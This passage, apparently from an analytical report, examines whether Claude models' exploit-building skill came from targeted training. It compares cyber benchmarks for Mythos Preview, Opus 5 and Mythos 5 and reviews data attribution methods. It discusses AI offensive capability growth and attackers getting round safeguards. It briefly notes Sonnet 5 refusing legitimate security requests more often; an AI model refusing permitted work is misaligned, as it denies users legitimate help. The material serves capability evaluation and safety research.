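$$\left(\tfrac{2}{300}\right)^{1/20} \approx 0.78 \quad\text{for Opus 4.6 and}\quad 0.72^{1/20} \approx 0.98 \quad\text{for Mythos Preview.}$$

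The chance of failing a step would have dropped from 22 per cent to under 2 per cent, and assuming more or fewer steps hardly changes the ratio between the two rates.

The steps are not equally hard. Mythos Preview may have got past one obstacle that had stopped earlier models on the two favourite flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, did better once Anthropic removed those flaws. Anthropic guesses, from reading a few transcripts, that Sonnet 4.6 recognised them as promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored other flaws more deeply when they were gone. If so, a fairly narrow improvement could account for much of the rise from 2 to 181. It would not explain the gains on ExploitGym, which covers many kinds of software.

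### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking skill. They attribute this skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

This is plausible because the model searches for vulnerabilities in much the same way as a model repairs ordinary bugs. It typically reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, runs the program to check, and repeats. The earlier evidence that repair training doesn't help with hacking came from a model too weak to be a good test.

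Anthropic also has evidence that the model improved in general. Its index of hundreds of benchmarks rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where one divides the two periods. If hacking skill follows general skill, both should jump. But most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic doesn't say in the system card how many test security. If many do, the index rose partly because hacking skill did.

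The system card credits the identifiable general gains to specific advances by human researchers. Anthropic interviewed the people involved to check that AI hadn't done the work, but it withheld the details as "research-sensitive" and gave more information only to outside reviewers. This passage is about whether AI is speeding up AI research and doesn't discuss where the hacking skill came from.

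Anthropic's researchers know what went into the model, so their explanation deserves considerable weight. But they published no ablation or other experiment that isolates the cause of its hacking skill.

### The case for direct training

The rival hypothesis is that Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to go through serious reinforcement learning on cyberattack and defence tasks. The researcher who proposed it in a post called it highly speculative and claimed no inside information. The researcher also wrote that Anthropic had never, as far as they could tell, said where the skill came from, so the post does not respond to the denial by Carlini and colleagues.

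Its main argument is based on how uneven the gains were. Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering and less in most other areas. A larger model trained on more text usually improves a little at everything, whereas a sharp gain in one field usually means the developer built tasks and rewards for that field. Mathematics and coding had both shown such gains after developers targeted them.

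The trends in the last section give this some support. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's estimates for software engineering barely changed the pace of progress, but the model far exceeded AISI's cyber trend. Epoch AI separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, which makes the spike narrower still. But long chains of steps exaggerate differences in skill, so exploit tests would show a larger jump than most benchmarks even if the model had improved equally in every skill.

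Another argument for the hypothesis is that hacking would be convenient to train. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best on tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, and attacks fit that description well. Open-source software supplies plenty of practice targets, and a developer that already trains coding agents has most of the tools it needs. Anthropic had also been building cyber tests for its safety assessments, which it could have turned into training tasks. Carlini and colleagues confirm that memory errors are easy to check. When Opus 4.6 reported 112 such bugs in Firefox, all of them were genuine. But they were explaining their choice of test, and the ease of training a skill this way doesn't show that Anthropic did it.

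Two versions of the same model provide more telling evidence. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. Further training doesn't normally change a model's size, so size can't explain the difference. The late gain suggests that the last stages of training mattered a lot, which fits the direct-training hypothesis. It fits Anthropic's account equally well if those stages consisted of ordinary coding and agent tasks.

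The researcher also predicted that open-weight models would probably reach similar skill within a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's ranges. This doesn't help much to explain where the hacking skill came from, because Moonshot says it cut hacking data from that model before releasing the weights.

### What developers had said about deliberate training

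Six months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described the hacking skills of earlier Claude models as by-products of building useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, a small research team set out to improve the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, patch them and test simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. The team "deliberately avoided" work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

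Sonnet 4.5 also improved on tests of attack. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 76.5 per cent when allowed ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9 per cent for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt than Opus 4.1, released only two months earlier, did with ten. Anthropic credits the team's work for the result, but Sonnet 4.5 also differed from earlier models in other ways, and the post includes no version without the security training. At the least, a developer can train a model only for defence and still make it much better at breaking into systems.

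OpenAI made the plainest statement of direct training in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), which describes that model as the first it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". In December 2025, OpenAI had said that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had stronger cyber skills than anything it had released before. Together, these statements imply that GPT-5.2-Codex reached that level without direct training in finding vulnerabilities, which makes it a loose precedent for Anthropic's account.

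GPT-5.3-Codex is also a rough check on how much direct training achieves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.2-Codex:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's simulated network attacks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
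| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The system card also reports no material change on professional capture-the-flag challenges. But the announcement reports a rise from 67.4 to 77.6 per cent on capture-the-flag challenges, perhaps because the challenges or the scoring differed.

The skill that OpenAI says it trained hardly changed on these tests. The larger gains came in long attacks on networks, and the model's score on a benchmark of general command-line work also rose, from 64.0 to 77.3 per cent. This is weak evidence against the idea that direct training always produces a large improvement, because OpenAI didn't disclose how much of this training it did, learning to find a flaw is different from learning to exploit one, and Irregular tested the two models with different supporting software.

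### What "explicitly train" leaves open

Anthropic denies explicit training in a sentence that comes straight after the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox results, so "these capabilities" could mean only building exploits, or it could mean all of the model's security skills, including finding flaws. On the narrower reading, the denial could be honest even if Anthropic had continued the Sonnet 4.5 programme of defensive training. In its 2025 post, Anthropic said its next step was to make Claude reliable at writing and reviewing patches, but it hasn't said whether that work went into Mythos Preview.

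A developer could give a model other useful practice at hacking and still say, with some justification, that it had not "explicitly" trained the model to hack. A large collection of repair tasks may include some security bugs, as the Qwen team's did. To confirm that it has fixed a vulnerability, a model may first have to trigger it, and CyberForge's pipeline failed most often at producing inputs that do this. A developer might also include capture-the-flag puzzles as hard reasoning problems.

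The published description of the training data doesn't help identify where the hacking skill came from. The Mythos Preview system card mentions only public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models produced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeat this description. The Opus 5 card describes Opus 5, a later model, as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks".

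The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. If Anthropic had rewarded the model for successful attacks, its statement would be false on any fair reading. If it rewarded the model for finding and fixing flaws, the statement could be true and the rival hypothesis half right, since that hypothesis includes training on defence. Epoch AI's review makes this second possibility somewhat less plausible, because defensive training should mainly improve the finding of flaws, and the clearest gain was in exploiting them. But earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which left less room for visible improvement.

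By Anthropic's account, the skill was unintended because the training did not target it. Anthropic did expect gains of this kind, since the 2025 post says that Claude develops cyber skills as it improves in general, but it seems to have published no forecast of their size. In March 2026 it cautiously described Opus 4.6 as "currently" far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic values Mythos Preview's help to defenders, but was worried enough about the exploits to restrict access.

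### Disclosures that would settle the dispute

The most useful disclosure would be a list of what Anthropic rewarded in training. If any reward depended on a working exploit or a captured flag, the direct-training hypothesis would be at least partly right. If none did, that hypothesis would fail in its strong form, leaving open how much defensive and repair data contributed. Anthropic would have to include security tasks from general coding collections and explain how it decided which tasks belonged on the list.

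Instead of publishing such a list, Anthropic could let outside reviewers inspect the security data confidentially and report what they found. It has already shown them confidential details about the model's general gains.

Scores from the snapshots that Anthropic takes during training would help too, since they would show whether exploit-building improved alone, in a stage rich in security tasks, or along with everything else. It would also help to know how many months ahead of trend the model was on general benchmarks, excluding security tests. A lead of about seven months there would mean that its cyber skill did not stand out from its other skills.

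None of this would separate the effects of defensive data from those of ordinary coding data if Anthropic used both in the same stage. Separating them would require retraining from an earlier snapshot with neutral coding tasks in place of every security task, including any that Anthropic regards as purely defensive. Repeating the late stages of training for a model of this size would be expensive. A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain, but it might never build exploits with either kind of data, and the experiment then couldn't distinguish their effects.

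## Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5: holding back cyber training

Anthropic published no experiment showing where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from, but over the next few months it released four models whose hacking skill it had tried to limit. It experimented with reducing the skill while training Opus 4.7, and says it then left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Opus 5 was still far better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits. This is some of the best public evidence that offensive skill can grow without training aimed at it, though the strength of the evidence depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as a cyber task.

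Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper class of model, Opus is the class above it, and Mythos is the most capable. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The public gets the same model under the name Fable 5, with extra safeguards that block risky work in security and biology.

### From reducing the skill to leaving it out

Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, soon after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing certain cyber skills "differentially" during training, which presumably means without reducing other skills as much. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing models like Mythos Preview more widely.

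Ordinary coding skill clearly did not fall, as Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4 for Opus 4.6. Hacking skill doesn't seem to have fallen either, at least on CyberGym, where Opus 4.6 reproduced 67 per cent of the known vulnerabilities and Anthropic later reported 73.1 per cent for Opus 4.7. The attempt to limit it may still have partly worked, since the score might have risen further otherwise. Only a comparison with a normally trained Opus 4.7 could show that, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published one.

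Leaving cyber tasks out of training is a weaker measure than trying to reduce the skill, because the model can still pick it up from the rest of its training. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, that it "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. It hadn't mentioned this in the chapter on cyber tests in Opus 4.8's system card two months earlier.

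Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 in three of Anthropic's four cyber tests. Its CyberGym score rose to 78.8 per cent, and it built a working Firefox exploit in 8.8 per cent of trials, up from 1.2 per cent. Anthropic judged the two models roughly equal on the fourth test, OSS-Fuzz. Some of the improvement could have come from Anthropic no longer trying to reduce the skill. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is more useful because Anthropic made both under the same stated policy.

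Sonnet 5, which followed on 30 June, is the only one of these models whose score dropped sharply on a cyber test. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7 per cent of the CyberGym vulnerabilities, compared with 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a fall of that size isn't chance. Yet Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on the other three tests. On OSS-Fuzz, for example, it found a flaw in 54.5 per cent of targets, up from 31.6.

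Perhaps Sonnet 4.6 benefited from the defensive security training that Anthropic began with Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 5 didn't receive it. Anthropic hasn't said whether Sonnet 4.6 had that training. Or Sonnet 5 may have been less willing to do the tasks. Anthropic had switched off its external safeguards for the test, but a model can still refuse by itself, and in separate tests Sonnet 5 refused both malicious and legitimate security requests more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. Reluctance would probably have lowered the OSS-Fuzz score too, but that score rose.

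A CyberGym score for Opus 5 would have helped show whether the drop was related to the missing cyber training. Anthropic stopped reporting CyberGym scores with Opus 5 because it considered the test saturated, meaning the best models scored at or near the maximum. The highest score Anthropic had reported was 83.8 per cent.

### Opus 5 and Opus 4.8

The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5. Anthropic ran all of these tests with safeguards off.

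| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | Find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and at least trigger a crash | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top grade | Take full control of the program through a flaw it has found | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
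| ExploitBench | Build a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript software | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Two figures appear for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz because Anthropic's system cards contradict each other. The model succeeded on 38.5 per cent of targets according to the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but on 61.5 per cent according to those for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, which give 38.5 per cent as the failure rate. One pair of cards probably has the successes and failures swapped.

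The higher figure for Opus 4.8, 61.5 per cent, looks more likely to be right. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5, which scored 54.5 per cent, as slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz, and that description would not fit if Opus 4.8 had scored 38.5 per cent. If 61.5 per cent is right, the share of targets on which the model found a flaw rose by 18 points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, not by the 41 points that the figures in the Opus 5 card imply. The 41-point rise is therefore doubtful evidence of how fast this skill grows without cyber training.

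The exploit results don't have this problem, and they show a large rise. ExploitBench scores each attempt on 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the model's choosing, so a model can show progress long before it completes an exploit. In the version of the test where the software prompts a model to continue if it stops early, Opus 4.8 demonstrated an average of 5.56 capabilities and Opus 5 demonstrated 10.14.

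Opus 5 produced the 99 complete exploits in 410 attempts, ten at each of the 41 bugs. Each bug can account for at most ten exploits, so Opus 5 must have exploited at least ten different bugs. Getting past one obstacle might largely explain Mythos Preview's Firefox result, but it is a much less plausible explanation for Opus 5's rise on ExploitBench.

The Firefox test shows in more detail where the improvement happened. Anthropic gives a model half marks for gaining partial control of the program and full marks for producing a working exploit. The table below converts Anthropic's percentages into numbers of trials, out of 250 for each model.

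| Model | At least partial control | Working exploit | Share of partial successes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 88 | 3 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 217 | 177 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 4.8 already gained partial control in more than two-thirds of trials but rarely got further. Opus 5 gained partial control somewhat more often and, when it did, was nearly five times as likely as Opus 4.8 to finish the exploit.

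Anthropic describes Opus 5 as almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them. That comparison is fair, but it could mislead readers about what changed from Opus 4.8. Opus 5 improved most at building exploits, the more dangerous of the two skills.

General improvements could plausibly have produced this. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes hard programming tasks, and that it is much better at checking its work and retrying until it succeeds. In one example, it traced a bug in a popular package manager to its root cause and fixed a case that the community's own patch had missed. Habits like these would also help a model build exploits. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, they carried over from security training to ordinary terminal work. In Opus 5, they may have carried over from ordinary work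 to security.

The rise on CyScenarioBench is smaller, at 9 points over Opus 4.8. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's challenges, so the gain is less than the value of a single challenge, about 11 points. Irregular built the benchmark from studies of real incidents, with simulated employees and defences that respond to the attacker. The model has to choose between courses of action, respect constraints and recover from its own mistakes.

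In the terms used for the earlier cases, the skill was untargeted, by Anthropic's account. Its offensive side was also unwanted, because the company had deliberately left out training that might produce it. The skill was hardly unforeseen, because Anthropic had expected such gains since 2025. But expecting that a skill will probably improve is different from predicting the size of the gain, in this case a rise from 22 to 131 Firefox exploits.

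The result also bears on the dispute over Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 capabilities, slightly above the 9.90 that Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview, the model it had considered too dangerous for general release less than four months earlier. Mythos Preview stayed ahead on Firefox exploits and on top-grade OSS-Fuzz results, where it had 12 to Opus 5's 4. If Anthropic really did keep cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, then something close to Mythos Preview's skill can arise without them. This makes the company's explanation of Mythos Preview more believable but doesn't prove it, since Mythos Preview may have acquired its skill in another way.

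### The gap to Mythos 5

Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4 per cent of OSS-Fuzz targets, Mythos 5 in 80.0 per cent and Mythos Preview in 76.7 per cent. These scores are so close that the models may have found nearly everything within reach on this test. If so, the test would miss a real difference in their ability to find flaws. The Firefox test can't show whether there is one, because Anthropic supplies the crashes.

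The evidence for a gap in exploitation is stronger. The OSS-Fuzz counts alone, 4 against 13, would be fairly weak evidence, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The Firefox counts, 131 against 221, are unlikely to differ that much by chance.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic frames this gap as deliberate, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's weakness on cyber offence partly to avoiding relevant training. The missing training explains the gap only if Mythos 5 did have such training, and Anthropic hasn't said that it did. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic describes the training data only in general terms and introduces the cyber tests without saying whether the model had practised similar tasks.

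If Mythos 5 also had no cyber training, as Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview would suggest, then leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5 can't explain why it fell behind Mythos 5. The cause would have to be something else, such as model size or the amount of other training.

If Mythos 5 did have cyber training, that training could account for some or all of the gap. In support of this, Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on many tests of coding and office work. If skill at exploitation simply followed general ability, Opus 5 should be about level there too. However, Anthropic says Opus 5 also remained behind Mythos 5 in biology research, which hacking practice is unlikely to explain. Mythos 5 may have a broader advantage on very hard problems that ordinary benchmarks mostly miss.

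I expect the answer is a mixture, but the published evidence isn't enough to estimate the proportions. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities a good deal by repeating its statement about Opus 5's training, word for word, about Mythos 5's.

### The UK institute's results

AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three of its cyber ranges, and Anthropic reproduces the findings in the Opus 5 system card. AISI concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview and could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them.

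Opus 5 completed 8 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, the small company network. AISI's result for Mythos 5 was 6 of 10, according to Anthropic. These results make it unlikely that Opus 5 was much worse, but they don't show that it was better, because two equally good models would differ by at least two attempts nearly half the time.

Opus 5 had mixed results on the two harder ranges. On Doing Life, which adds basic protections, it reached step 22 of 23, the furthest any model had reached by then, but it completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. On Cooling Tower, the industrial control system, Opus 5 didn't finish but completed more steps on average than Mythos 5. These results probably understate what the models can do. AISI later recorded two full runs of Doing Life by Mythos 5, which had completed none in its early tests.

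Anthropic's tests and AISI's ranges probably gave different results because they require different skills. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these and connect them over many steps, but rarely has to build a difficult new exploit, so Opus 5's weakness at finishing exploits would matter little there. CyScenarioBench, where Opus 5 scored 13 points below Mythos 5, also tests long attacks, but its defences respond, whereas AISI recorded alarms without acting on them. Mythos 5's advantage may appear mainly when defences respond, though nine challenges are too few to be confident of that.

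For an organisation with a small, poorly defended network, Opus 5 would therefore be about as dangerous as Mythos 5 in the hands of an attacker who could get round the safeguards. A developer that looked only at finished exploits would miss this, because Opus 5 is well short of Mythos 5 on that measure.

### Why this is not a controlled experiment

Anthropic has not published an ablation comparing versions of Opus 5 trained with and without cyber tasks. Its policy was to leave cyber tasks out of training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but it doesn't disclose how the two models differ in size, amount of reinforcement learning or other training data. Comparing them therefore suggests that training without cyber tasks was enough to produce a large gain in cyber skills, but doesn't show which part of the training produced it.

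Public information about the tests may also have influenced the results. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, by which time Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws and Anthropic had written about the experiment. ExploitBench likewise uses bugs that developers have already fixed. If the data included detailed public accounts of some of these bugs, Opus 5 might have had an advantage that had little to do with general skill.

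The results partly fit this worry. The gains were largest on Firefox and ExploitBench, which use known bugs. They were much smaller in top-grade OSS-Fuzz exploits, for which the model must find its own flaw, and on CyScenarioBench, which Irregular built from scratch and keeps private. But finding a flaw and exploiting it is harder than exploiting one the tester supplies, so a model with no prior knowledge of the bugs could well produce the same pattern. Testing both models on bugs that became public only after their training ended would help separate the two explanations. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview this way, using attacks on smart contracts.

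Anthropic also does not define "cyber tasks". In the launch post, it says it intentionally avoided such tasks. In the system card, it says it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on them, so some may have been included by accident. SecurityWeek describes the exclusion as covering offensive tasks, a narrower category that would have allowed training on finding and patching flaws. Anthropic's own wording seems broader, but a company could reasonably count fixing a security bug as either a cyber task or an ordinary coding task.

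Even a strict exclusion would leave a lot in, including ordinary debugging, any unlabelled security bugs among the repair tasks, and the security writing in the pretraining data. Anthropic doesn't say it filtered out any of that writing.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 partly on synthetic data generated by other models, but hasn't said which models or what the data contained. If a model that was good at hacking generated some of Opus 5's ordinary coding data, Opus 5 could have picked up some of the habits that made that model good at hacking, even if none of the examples were about security. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a filter that removed only security topics wouldn't prevent it.

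Anthropic's policy therefore tests only whether leaving out the most obvious source of hacking skill keeps that skill low, which is a narrower question than whether harmless data teaches hacking. In Opus 5, the skill clearly did not stay low. Anthropic could measure how much the policy limited the skill by retraining from an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 with and without added security tasks. To find out which of the remaining data produced the gain, Anthropic would instead have to remove parts of that data, and it isn't at all clear which parts to try first.

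### The gap two months later

Anthropic soon followed Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which it says substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reported, including OSS-Fuzz, Firefox and both exploit benchmarks. On 22 September, it released Opus 5.5. In its summary of the cyber tests, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every test it reported but showed no sign of being able to develop novel offensive capabilities.

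The Opus line had therefore caught up with the Mythos line in exploitation about two months after Opus 5 came out. Anthropic doesn't say in that summary whether it was still leaving out cyber tasks. If it was, general training closed the gap almost immediately, and leaving them out delayed the skill very little. If it had dropped the policy, new cyber training might be responsible. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 also performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most other work. Its hacking skill and general ability thus reached the Mythos level together, as one would expect if hacking skill mostly follows from general ability. However, Opus 5 had come close to that level in general work without matching it in exploitation.

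## Data attribution: can a skill be traced to its training data?

Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training data contributed to a skill, without retraining the model to test each part of the data. They could suggest which parts of Opus 5's training data to remove first in a retraining experiment. Researchers have used them with some success to trace facts, planted behaviours and simple arithmetic, mostly in small models, but nobody seems to have traced an offensive cyber skill.

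### What retraining measures

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset $D$ and wants to know how much one part of it, $S$, contributed to the model's test score. The contribution is

$$\Delta(S) = s(D) - s(D \setminus S),$$

where $s(D)$ is the score after training on everything and $s(D \setminus S)$ is the score after training in the same way without $S$. Retraining is the reference standard because it measures this difference directly, while every other method only predicts it.

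Testing each part of the data usually takes several training runs, because two runs on the same data can give different scores by chance. Testing combinations takes many more. With ten sources, there are ten ways to remove one source but 1,023 ways to remove at least one. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say that removing one example at a time takes too much compute to be practical for language models, and that even a common approximation takes hundreds of training runs.

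An invented example shows why combinations matter. A model trains on many sources, including A and B, and then attempts 100 test tasks.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40 |
| Everything except A | 31 |
| Everything except B | 37 |
| Everything except A and B | 22 |

The model loses 9 tasks without A, 3 without B, and 18 without either. That is 6 more than the two separate losses combined, which suggests that either source alone could teach what those 6 tasks require. Removing one source at a time therefore understates the contribution of overlapping sources. A developer who tested only B might dismiss the loss of 3 tasks as chance, even though the model loses 9 more tasks if B is removed after A.

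One way to divide the credit is to average over the order of removal. The model loses 9 tasks if A is removed first and 15 if A is removed after B, an average of 12. It loses 3 tasks if B is removed first and 9 if B is removed after A, an average of 6. The two averages add up to the full 18. Economists call these averages Shapley values. They are fair, but they take far too much compute for a large model because each additional source doubles the number of training runs.

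The error can also go the other way when two sources depend on each other, as pretraining and reinforcement learning did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The losses from removing each source separately then add up to more than the loss from removing both.

### Estimates from gradients and representations

Most alternatives to retraining start from the model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a piece of text badly. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly. An influence function combines two such gradients. In the standard form, which Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, also use, it is

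$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is a test question with its answer, $\hat\theta$ is the list of trained parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. The symbol $\top$ turns the first gradient from a column into a row, so the product is a single number. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives describing how the training loss curves around the trained parameters, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The result estimates how the test loss would change if training gave $z$ slightly more weight, so a negative result means that the example helps.

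To predict the effect of removing many examples, a researcher adds up their scores and reverses the sign. But addition can't account for overlap between examples. In the invented example, a method that correctly predicted the separate effects of removing A and B would predict a joint loss of 12, when the actual loss is 18.

The Hessian also has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, credit Grosse and colleagues with approximations that work for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They also describe a dispute over how to interpret the scores. Basu and colleagues argued that the underlying approximation fails in deep networks. Bae and colleagues replied that the scores are still useful because they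 estimate how the model would respond to an example while staying close to its current predictions, which differs somewhat from the effect of retraining from scratch.

Gradient similarity compares the two gradients directly, without the Hessian. If a training example and a test question push the parameters in similar directions, the method scores the example as influential. Some versions add up these scores over several snapshots of the model saved during training.

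Representation-based methods compare the model's internal activity as it processes the training example and the test question. They often take even less compute, but they assume that similar examples are influential and do not estimate how removing an example from the training data would change the model.

Researchers can check any of these estimates with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They remove $M$ random subsets of the data, retrain after each removal and calculate

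$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big((\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_M),\ (f_1, \dots, f_M)\big),$$

where $\hat f_j$ is the predicted test loss without subset $j$, $f_j$ is the measured one, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their rankings. An LDS of 1 means that the method put the removals in exactly the right order, and 0 is what guessing would give.

### An arithmetic skill in very small models

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used this check on a model while it was acquiring a skill. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, which gave them control over all the training data. Half the data was filtered web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short code traces.

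The training data contained problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models that had seen no arithmetic solved none of them. The larger model solved all 200 by a third of the way through its training. This result is a small, harmless analogue of a hazardous skill emerging without any examples in the data, although the researchers hoped the arithmetic skill would emerge.

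The attribution method MAGIC works backwards through the model's training steps to calculate how a tiny change in the weight of each block of text would have changed the final loss. It doesn't need the Hessian. The calculation is exact for tiny changes, but removing a block is not a tiny change, so the scores still need checking against retraining.

The method failed over a whole training run. The running value in the calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over 30,518 steps, so about 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the running value kept all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which is no better than chance with the 12 subsets tested.

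Attribution worked far better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four snapshots of the larger model, trained each for another 100 steps and applied attribution only to those steps. For each stretch, they made 48 separate removals, each of 1 per cent of the data.

| Stage | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
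| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

Gradient similarity, checked on the same removals in two of these stretches, reached only 0.21 and 0.13. It rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, as most people would expect, so a developer who judged it by whether the answer looked sensible would have trusted it.

The good results hold only over short stretches of training. In one set of tests on the smaller model, LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The check also takes a lot of compute. For a single stretch of the larger model's training, the 48 retraining runs processed about 40 per cent as much text as the model's entire training had.

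The scores also explain changes in loss rather than in the number of problems solved. In the stretches where the researchers compared the two, the number solved rose only slightly, from 1 to 8 at most. The method traced the gradual improvement that came before the jump in correct answers. That might be useful as an early warning, but for a skill such as exploitation, developers most want an explanation of the jump.

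### Categories of data and individual examples

Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text in four runs that differed only in settings such as batch size. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from runs with different random seeds were no more similar. An accurate list of the examples that taught a model its skill in one run would therefore be of little use for another run, even on identical data.

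The pattern across formats was much more stable. Worked examples and single sums were over-represented among the most influential blocks, but about equally so among the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent. The scores therefore show which formats the model was sensitive to, but not which ones helped it.

To measure the benefit, the team went back to the point where the skill first appeared and removed an eighth of the data at a time. The table gives the average of three runs.

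| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148.0 |
| Worked examples | 0.0 |
| Single sums | 126.0 |
| Code traces | 139.0 |
| Descriptions in words | 143.7 |
| Web text | 163.0 |

The three runs without random blocks solved 143, 146 and 155 problems, so the small losses in the table could be due to chance. The gain from removing web text is misleading because the removal also increased arithmetic's share of the remaining data.

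The fall to zero without worked examples may mean that the models lacked the arithmetic, familiarity with the test's layout, or both, because worked examples are also the only format that matches that layout. Layout had a large effect on these models, some of which solved up to 99 per cent of a set of problems in one layout and at most 2 per cent of the same problems in ordinary English. SWE-agent-LM's poor results in hacking competitions are hard to interpret for the same reason, since it seemed to struggle with the format of the challenges.

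The result for single sums is more informative because they match neither the layout of the test nor its chains of operations. When they were removed from the training data, the model still solved 22 fewer problems, about 15 per cent of the total. Practice at separate steps evidently helped the model with a task that combines them. This is direct experimental support for the idea that harmless data can teach a skill through shared steps, though arithmetic is very different from writing software.

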